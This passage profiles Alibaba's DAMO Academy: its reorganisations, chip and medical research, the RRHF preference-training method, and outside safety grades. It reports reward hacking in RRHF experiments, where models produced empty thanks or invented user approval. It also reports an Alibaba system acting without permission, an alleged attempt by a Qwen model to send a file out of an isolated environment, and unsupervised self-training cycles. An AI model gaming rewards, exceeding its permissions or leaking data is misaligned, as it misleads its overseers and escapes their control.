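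M6's researchers went on to build Qwen, but Qwen is not a later version of M6. Their experience training very large models probably helped, although the papers don't show how much. The April 2023 chatbot may have been closer to DAMO's earlier models, since it appeared five months before Qwen's technical report.

### Laboratories moved and closed

DAMO also lost its autonomous driving lab in 2023. The lab, whose main product was a driverless delivery vehicle, moved to Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics arm. In August the South China Morning Post's *Alibaba’s Damo Academy offers free access to 100 AI patents* still listed autonomous driving and quantum computing among the fields of DAMO's 16 laboratories.

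In November DAMO closed the quantum laboratory and gave its equipment to Zhejiang University, whose president had joined the institute's advisory board in 2017. DAMO presented the gift as a way to develop quantum technology with the university. The Chinese press attributed the closure to budget and profitability. Both explanations could be true. Quantum computing was far from producing income, and Jack Ma had wanted DAMO to support itself.

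Most of the 13 leading researchers DAMO had gathered in its first two years had also left or no longer had a central role by June 2026, according to 连线Insight. The article names two exceptions, Zhou Jingren and the database specialist Li Feifei. The Chinese press had nicknamed the 13 the "sweeping monks", after a temple sweeper in Jin Yong's novels who turns out to be a supreme fighter.

### Token Foundry and a new research institute

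Lin Junyang left Alibaba in March 2026, along with several senior colleagues. 连线Insight wrote that the team lost nearly half its strength overnight, but gave no headcount. Zhou temporarily took charge of Qwen. According to *周靖人走下主舞台* (正见TrueView, 2026), Lin later founded a start-up, Pragmatik Labs.

Alibaba then reorganised its AI work four times in six months:

- On 16 March it formed Alibaba Token Hub, a group of five AI units that included Tongyi Lab, under the direct control of chief executive Eddie Wu.
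- On 8 April it turned Tongyi Lab into a full business unit under Zhou, who gave up his post as chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud. He also became chief AI architect on a new technology committee led by Wu.
- On 8 June it merged that unit with Future Life Lab, a team from its shopping business that had built the video model Happy Horse. Wu took direct charge of the result, Token Foundry.
- In August it gathered its AI businesses into two divisions, one for cloud computing and chips and the other for models and applications. Both report to Wu.

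The names reflect Alibaba's plan to sell the output of its models by the token. *Alibaba forges Token Foundry as it hammers AI ambitions into shape* (Chen, 2026) describes the June merger as part of an effort to earn money from AI and unite the company's businesses around one strategy. 连线Insight adds that AI teams in Alibaba Cloud, DAMO, the shopping business and local services had been duplicating one another's work. This is plausible, since training large models is expensive and only the chief executive could move budgets and staff between these businesses.

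In the June reorganisation Zhou became Alibaba's chief scientist and head of a new AI Future Research Institute. Five days later 钛媒体's *据报道，阿里首席科学家周靖人已提交离职申请* relayed reports that he had resigned. Alibaba told 林 on 14 June that this was a rumour and that people were organising to spread it online. Later evidence supports the denial. Shen's *Hard work and endurance* (2026) still called him chief scientist on 23 June, and he spoke under that title at a conference in Shanghai on 10 September.

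Sources disagree on whether the new post was a promotion. 凤凰网科技's *阿里巴巴成立Token Foundry事业部，由CEO吴泳铭负责* (2026) described Zhou's new title as the highest academic rank in Alibaba's technology system and the appointment as recognition of his contribution. 林 attributed almost the same words to an unnamed insider, so they probably came from the company. 正见TrueView argued that Zhou had gained titles but lost authority. He did lose control of the main model team. He introduced seven new models at Alibaba's annual conference in September 2025, but was not among the speakers a year later.

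Liu Dayiheng, whom Alibaba had named head of Qwen the day before, spoke at the 2026 conference instead. Liu co-wrote the first Qwen report but neither of the two M6 papers, so Qwen's leader now comes from outside the original M6 group.

The new institute's task is to explore frontier AI and look for breakthroughs in the next generation of the technology. Alibaba asked DAMO to do similar work in 2017, but DAMO's fields also included quantum computing, chips and financial technology. The new institute's launch was also more modest. DAMO began with seven planned laboratories, an advisory board and a share of a RMB 100 billion pledge, while Chen and 凤凰网科技 mention no budget, staff or research programme for the new institute. The new institute now handles long-range AI research, while DAMO works mostly on particular applications and hardware.

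### DAMO's present work

In August 2026 DAMO advertised 15 research topics to attract outstanding graduates. *阿里达摩院开放15项芯片与AI研究课题，启动“阿里星”顶尖人才招募* (凤凰网科技, 2026) names eleven of them. Seven are about chips and their software, including chips for large models, compilers and faster processors. The other four are foundation models for medicine, medical agents that work with several kinds of data, industrial decision-making and standards for AI video. None of the eleven is the development of general-purpose language models like those DAMO built in 2021.

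The processor work centres on XuanTie, a family of designs that use RISC-V, an open instruction set that companies can use without paying a licence fee. An instruction set is the basic list of commands a processor understands. Early XuanTie designs were mostly for small devices, but in 2025 DAMO introduced the C930 for servers.

DAMO combines mathematical optimisation with machine learning for industrial decision-making. Optimisation searches for the best plan that satisfies a set of written rules, such as the capacity of each power line. Machine learning estimates quantities the rules don't specify, such as tomorrow's demand for electricity. In its 2023 list of trends, DAMO suggested using the combination to balance power grids, manage ports and assign parking stands to aircraft.

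The institute also works on robots. In August 2025 it released the open-weight models RynnVLA, which turns camera images and written instructions into movements, and RynnEC, which identifies objects and their positions in a scene.

Two years earlier, in August 2023, DAMO had made 100 of its older patents free to use, mainly to help small and medium-sized companies, as tech360.tv's *Alibaba Shares Cutting-Edge AI Tech Through Damo Academy* (2023) also reported. They covered image and video processing, traffic signal recognition and the detection of counterfeit goods in online shops, and three concerned cancer treatment. The patents joined a national scheme with more than 6,800 others, for which small businesses pay at most RMB 50,000 a year.

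DAMO's strongest published evidence is in medicine. In November 2023, its researchers and several hospitals presented PANDA, a program that looks for pancreatic cancer, in Nature Medicine. Doctors usually find this cancer too late to operate. To look for it on a CT scan, they normally inject a dye that makes tumours easier to see. PANDA works on the dye-free scans that hospitals already take in large numbers for other reasons.

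The researchers trained PANDA on scans of 3,208 patients from one hospital and tested it on 6,239 patients from ten others. They also compared it with radiologists reading the same kind of scan. PANDA's sensitivity, the share of cancers it found, was 34.1 percentage points above the radiologists' average. Its specificity, the share of patients without the cancer it correctly cleared, was 6.3 points higher. The radiologists were at a disadvantage because they do not normally diagnose this cancer without the dye.

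In a larger test on 20,530 consecutive hospital patients, PANDA found 92.9% of abnormal growths in the pancreas, including harmless ones, and correctly cleared 99.9% of patients who had none. Even at that rate, screening 100,000 healthy people would produce about 100 false alarms. Pancreatic cancer is so rare that this is several times the number of cases doctors could expect to find in a group of that size. PANDA is therefore easier to justify as a second check on scans that patients need anyway than as a reason to scan everyone.

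## AI safety and governance: research, company rules and outside assessments

DAMO's clearest contribution to AI safety is RRHF, a method its researchers published in 2023 for training language models on human preferences. The ethics rules and safety commitments that cover Alibaba's models come from Alibaba Group and Alibaba Cloud. Outside assessors grade Alibaba Cloud rather than DAMO.

### Content filtering in M6

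M6's developers, Lin and colleagues, addressed safety by filtering the training data. Their dataset standards excluded illegal content such as pornography and violence. They ran an in-house spam detector over the text and deleted sentences containing words related to "certain political issues" or pornography, or words from a list of obscene terms. They then used classifiers and hand-written rules to remove images with illegal content.

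The political filter went beyond the stated standards, and the researchers did not name the issues it covered. This kind of word filter ignores meaning, so it deletes news reports and warnings along with abuse, and lets through harmful advice written in ordinary words. To prevent the model from giving such advice, developers have to train it in how to answer.

### RRHF: training on ranked answers

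In 2023 the main way to do this was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI had used for InstructGPT and the Qwen team later used for Qwen-Chat. Engineers first fine-tune the language model on example answers, then train a second network, the reward model, to score answers by how much people would like them. The language model then writes new answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts it to earn higher scores. PPO has many settings to tune and needs four models in memory: the model being trained, a frozen copy used to keep it from drifting too far, the reward model, and a value model that estimates the expected score.

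*RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) replaced the last step with something closer to ordinary fine-tuning. The name stands for "Rank Responses to Align Language Models with Human Feedback". All six authors list DAMO Academy as their affiliation, and one also lists Tsinghua University.

The method starts with several answers to the same question *x*. They can come from the model itself, from other models such as ChatGPT, or from people. A reward model or a human judge gives each answer $y_i$ a score $r_i$. The model in training then computes how probable it finds each answer:

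$$p_i=\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \log P(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t}),$$

where $y_{i,t}$ is the answer's *t*-th token and $|y_i|$ is its length in tokens. Without the division by length, long answers would look improbable simply because they contain more tokens. Training minimises the loss

$$L=\sum_{r_i<r_j}\max(0,\,p_i-p_j)\;-\;\sum_t\log P(y_{b,t}\mid x,y_{b,<t}),$$

where $y_b$ is the answer with the highest score. The first sum adds a penalty for every pair in which the model finds the worse answer more probable. The second is ordinary fine-tuning on the best answer.

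Suppose the judge ranks answer A above B and B above C, and the model gives them average log probabilities of −1.2, −0.8 and −1.0. The model scores B above A, which adds 0.4 to the ranking penalty, and C above A, which adds 0.2. B and C are in the right order and add nothing, so the penalty is 0.6. If A has 10 tokens, its total log probability is −12, so the second part of the loss is 12 and the whole loss is 12.6. Training reduces the loss by making A more probable and B and C less probable. Only the order of the judge's scores affects the loss, so it doesn't matter whether A scored slightly or far above B.

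Because RRHF collects its answers before training starts, it doesn't need the frozen copy or the value model. It added about 30 lines to existing fine-tuning code. Generating the answers took four to six hours on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs, and training took about the same amount of time.

### What the RRHF experiments found

The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a collection of conversations in which people marked the better of two answers. They started from three models with 7 billion parameters: LLaMA, Alpaca (a version of LLaMA that Stanford researchers trained to follow instructions), and Alpaca further fine-tuned on the preferred answers. The table gives the average score from a reward model, and higher is better.

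| Starting model | Before | After PPO | After RRHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | −1.89 | −1.62 | −1.34 |
| Alpaca | −1.18 | −1.03 | −1.03 |
| Alpaca with extra fine-tuning | −1.46 | −1.25 | −1.19 |

A different way of sampling answers raised the Alpaca result to −0.96. But the same reward model scored the answers in both training and testing, and it matched the human choices in its own data only 68.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The human comparison is therefore better evidence. Judges preferred RRHF to PPO in 27% of cases, preferred PPO in 25% and called the rest a tie. RRHF matched PPO with a much simpler procedure, but the paper has little evidence that people would prefer RRHF's answers.

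A model's score depended heavily on the answers it learned from. With only the two answers per question in the dataset, all three starting models ended at −1.31. Adding four of Alpaca's own answers raised its score to about −1.03, close to the average for the best answer in each training set (−0.95). In effect, RRHF trains a model to produce on its first attempt roughly what it could already achieve by writing several answers and picking the best. Repeating the process with the improved model raised the score slightly further, to −0.94 after three rounds. Without the ranking penalty, a comparable run scored −1.14 instead of −1.03.

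The most interesting result for safety is a case of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. When the model wrote fresh answers during training, as it does in PPO, its score rose to 0.34, but its answers turned into friendly, meaningless thanks and offers of help. In other runs it learned to add an imaginary exchange in which it asked whether its response was harmless and helpful and the user agreed. The researchers cut off these additions before scoring. Bringing back PPO's frozen copy made the answers sensible again and gave a score of −0.86, but also brought back some of the complexity that RRHF was meant to avoid.

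A combined score for helpfulness and harmlessness can be a poor measure of safety, as one of the paper's sample conversations shows. A user who has just learned that vinegar whitens clothes is thinking of using Clorox, a brand of bleach, as well. The RRHF model's answer supports the idea, while the answer in the dataset warns that Clorox is more toxic. Mixing bleach and vinegar releases chlorine gas. Yuan and colleagues present their sample answers as evidence that RRHF gives more detail.

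The researchers also trained a chatbot, Wombat, using ChatGPT to score responses instead of a human-trained reward model. On a test of 80 questions, Wombat beat Alpaca by 616 points to 567 but lost to ChatGPT by 548 to 669. The researchers attributed the loss mainly to weaker reasoning. They warned that malicious or harmful scores could train a model to give unsafe answers, because the method favors whichever answers score highest.

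The Qwen team chose RLHF rather than RRHF for Alibaba's main models. In 2023, DAMO researchers reported that safety training is weaker in languages with little training data. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) finds the same pattern consistently across later studies.

### Alibaba's ethics committee and safety commitments

Alibaba Group set up a technology ethics committee in 2022. Its head was Cheng Li, the group's chief technology officer, and seven outside experts in technology, law and philosophy joined members from DAMO and from the legal and compliance teams, according to Alizila's *Alibaba’s CTO On Everything You Wanted To Know About AI Ethics*. DAMO therefore had a voice in the committee, but the principles are the group's. There are six:

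- being human-centric;
- inclusiveness and integrity;
- safety and reliability;
- privacy protection;
- being trustable and accountable;
- openness and collaboration.

Cheng called the committee a "gatekeeper for tech innovation" but did not say whether it could stop a product. His examples came mostly from online shopping. Recommendation algorithms that rely on clicks and sales favour shops that are already successful, so Alibaba had built a special section for new products and a model to spot promising ones from small merchants. Taobao had also begun hiding customers' phone numbers from sellers. His main example from generative AI was deepfakes.

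By 2025 the committee's head researcher was Fu Hongyu, who also ran the AI governance centre at AliResearch, Alibaba's policy research institute, according to a biography from the University of Hong Kong (2025). *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, an undated draft on global AI governance that Alibaba wrote with Tsinghua University, describes large language models as a possible step towards general AI and warns that AI could change the balance of power between countries. Alibaba also has a sustainability committee with three working groups, which cover technology ethics, supply chains and diversity, according to Alibaba Group's *Responsible tech for a sustainable future*.

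According to Alibaba Group's *Business integrity*, Qwen was among the first models certified at the "enhanced" level under China's national standard for generative AI safety. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, says such standards are formally voluntary. It adds that companies use them for the security assessments that Chinese rules require, and that regulators refer to them when judging compliance. The rules cover matters such as content labels, records of where training data came from and what a model must refuse to answer.

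No binding national rule in China explicitly addresses frontier risks, the dangers specific to the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. The certificate is probably good evidence that Qwen meets Chinese content and data requirements, but it provides little information about these risks.

Alibaba's commitments on frontier risks are more limited. It was not one of the 16 companies that signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Chinese companies introduced their own voluntary safety commitments that December, and the Future of Life Institute lists Alibaba Cloud as a signatory of the July 2025 version. One of the institute's reviewers dismissed such pledges as "generic and used only as a reference". As of June 2026, Alibaba had not published its own safety framework, a document that states which dangerous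 abilities a developer tests for and what it will do if a model has them.

In 2025, however, Alibaba's Qwen team released a practical tool called Qwen3Guard, a set of open-weight models that label prompts and answers as safe, unsafe or controversial. Developers can use it to filter the inputs and outputs of any chatbot. Like M6's word list, it controls content, but it can take a sentence's context into account.

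### Outside assessments

The 2026 index is the most detailed outside assessment of Alibaba's safety work. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a questionnaire. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University, then graded the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. The table compares Alibaba Cloud with Z.ai, another Chinese developer, and with Anthropic, which came first.

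| Area | Alibaba Cloud | Z.ai | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current harms | C− | C− | B− |
| Information sharing | D | D | B+ |
| Safety frameworks | D− | D− | B− |
| Governance and accountability | D− | F | B |
| Risk assessment | F | F | C+ |
| Existential safety | F | F | D+ |
| Overall (out of 4.3) | D− (0.87) | D− (0.88) | C+ (2.66) |

Alibaba Cloud came sixth. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), it had come last of eight with a score of 0.98. Its score has since fallen, but its rank rose because the scores of xAI and DeepSeek fell further and the new edition added the French company Mistral, which came last.

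Reviewers found that Qwen did better than expected on safety benchmarks and thought Alibaba was more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. They also credited the company with properly handling an incident in which an Alibaba system acted without permission. Alibaba received an F for risk assessment because it had published so little about tests for dangerous abilities.

An index of this kind measures disclosure as much as safety. Alibaba did not answer the questionnaire, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported. The institute admits it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. Some of the evidence has little to do with AI. Under governance, reviewers counted Alibaba's 2021 dismissal of an employee who had publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault. The index grades Alibaba Cloud,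 although Alibaba had moved the Qwen team in March to a separate group under its chief executive.

The institute that assessed the companies raises the main objection to comparing Chinese and American ones. American developers tend to make voluntary promises, while Chinese developers follow laws, official standards and even drafts of future rules, so a Chinese company that makes few promises may still take precautions. The institute therefore gave its reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules in each area. Its recommendations still describe deference to the government as "complete passivity" towards extreme risks. The objection is convincing for content and incident reporting, where Chinese law imposes real duties, but much weaker for frontier risks, where there are no binding rules. Z.ai and DeepSeek received the same three recommendations as Alibaba, word for word.

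The index also records American allegations that Alibaba helps the Chinese military. In October 2025 a senior Pentagon official told Congress that the company should be on a list of firms that do so. The next month the Financial Times reported on a White House memo with similar claims, which the newspaper could not verify. Alibaba called the claims "completely false".

Missing test results appear to be normal among Chinese developers. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine companies, including Alibaba, had released since 2021. Only 31 (3.6%) had published safety results of their own, and only nine had them by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Even if all 31 were Alibaba's, they would make up only about a tenth of the more than 300 models it had released by September 2025. However,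 many releases are small variants of earlier models, for which a separate test may add little, and companies may have run tests they did not publish.

In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere alleged that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a test file to a server in Beijing while running in an isolated environment, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* (2026). This would worry companies that run open-weight models on their own machines to keep their data private. But Cohere competes with Alibaba, and one attempted transfer does not prove that anyone designed the model to leak data. A model that can use software tools might also connect to an address that appeared in its training data.

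### Machine thinking and self-improvement

At Alibaba's annual conference on 22 September 2026, chief executive Eddie Wu estimated that "machine thinking" amounted to less than 3% of all human thinking and imagined it growing to 1,000 times the human amount, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy*. Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026) reported that he expected machines to eventually do 99.9% of cognitive work. These are the same forecast, since 1,000 parts out of 1,001 is 99.9%, and it implies growth of more than 33,000 times from the present level. It is unclear how Wu measures thinking, so the numbers are better read as a statement of ambition than as a testable prediction.

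Wu expected people to benefit, saying, "The more powerful AI becomes, the more powerful humans become." He expected machines to take on heavy workloads and leave people more time for creativity and enjoying life. Yicai Global's account of the speech includes nothing about how people would supervise machines that did nearly all the thinking.

At the same conference, Alibaba announced progress in recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better version of itself. Over a month, Qwen3.8-Max ran 33 cycles on its own training without human involvement. It designed the process, checked data, ran experiments and diagnosed errors. Its score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis rose from 40 to 45. In a separate experiment, the model worked for more than 60 hours on the design of a chip component and reduced the component's area by 42%.

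The five-point gain is hard to judge without knowing what human engineers would have achieved with the same time and computing power. The changes also came from further training of an existing model, and it is unclear whether each improved version ran the next cycle, which full recursion would require. Still, producing a measurably better model through a month of automated work is a substantial result, and Alibaba plans to apply its methods to much larger systems. It expects Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5 to have 5 to 10 trillion parameters, up to the size of M6-10T.

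Anthropic tests its models for several abilities, including automated AI research, because such research could speed up progress beyond what safety work can match. Alibaba had not published a framework, so outsiders had no way to know what level of self-improvement would lead it to add safeguards or stop.
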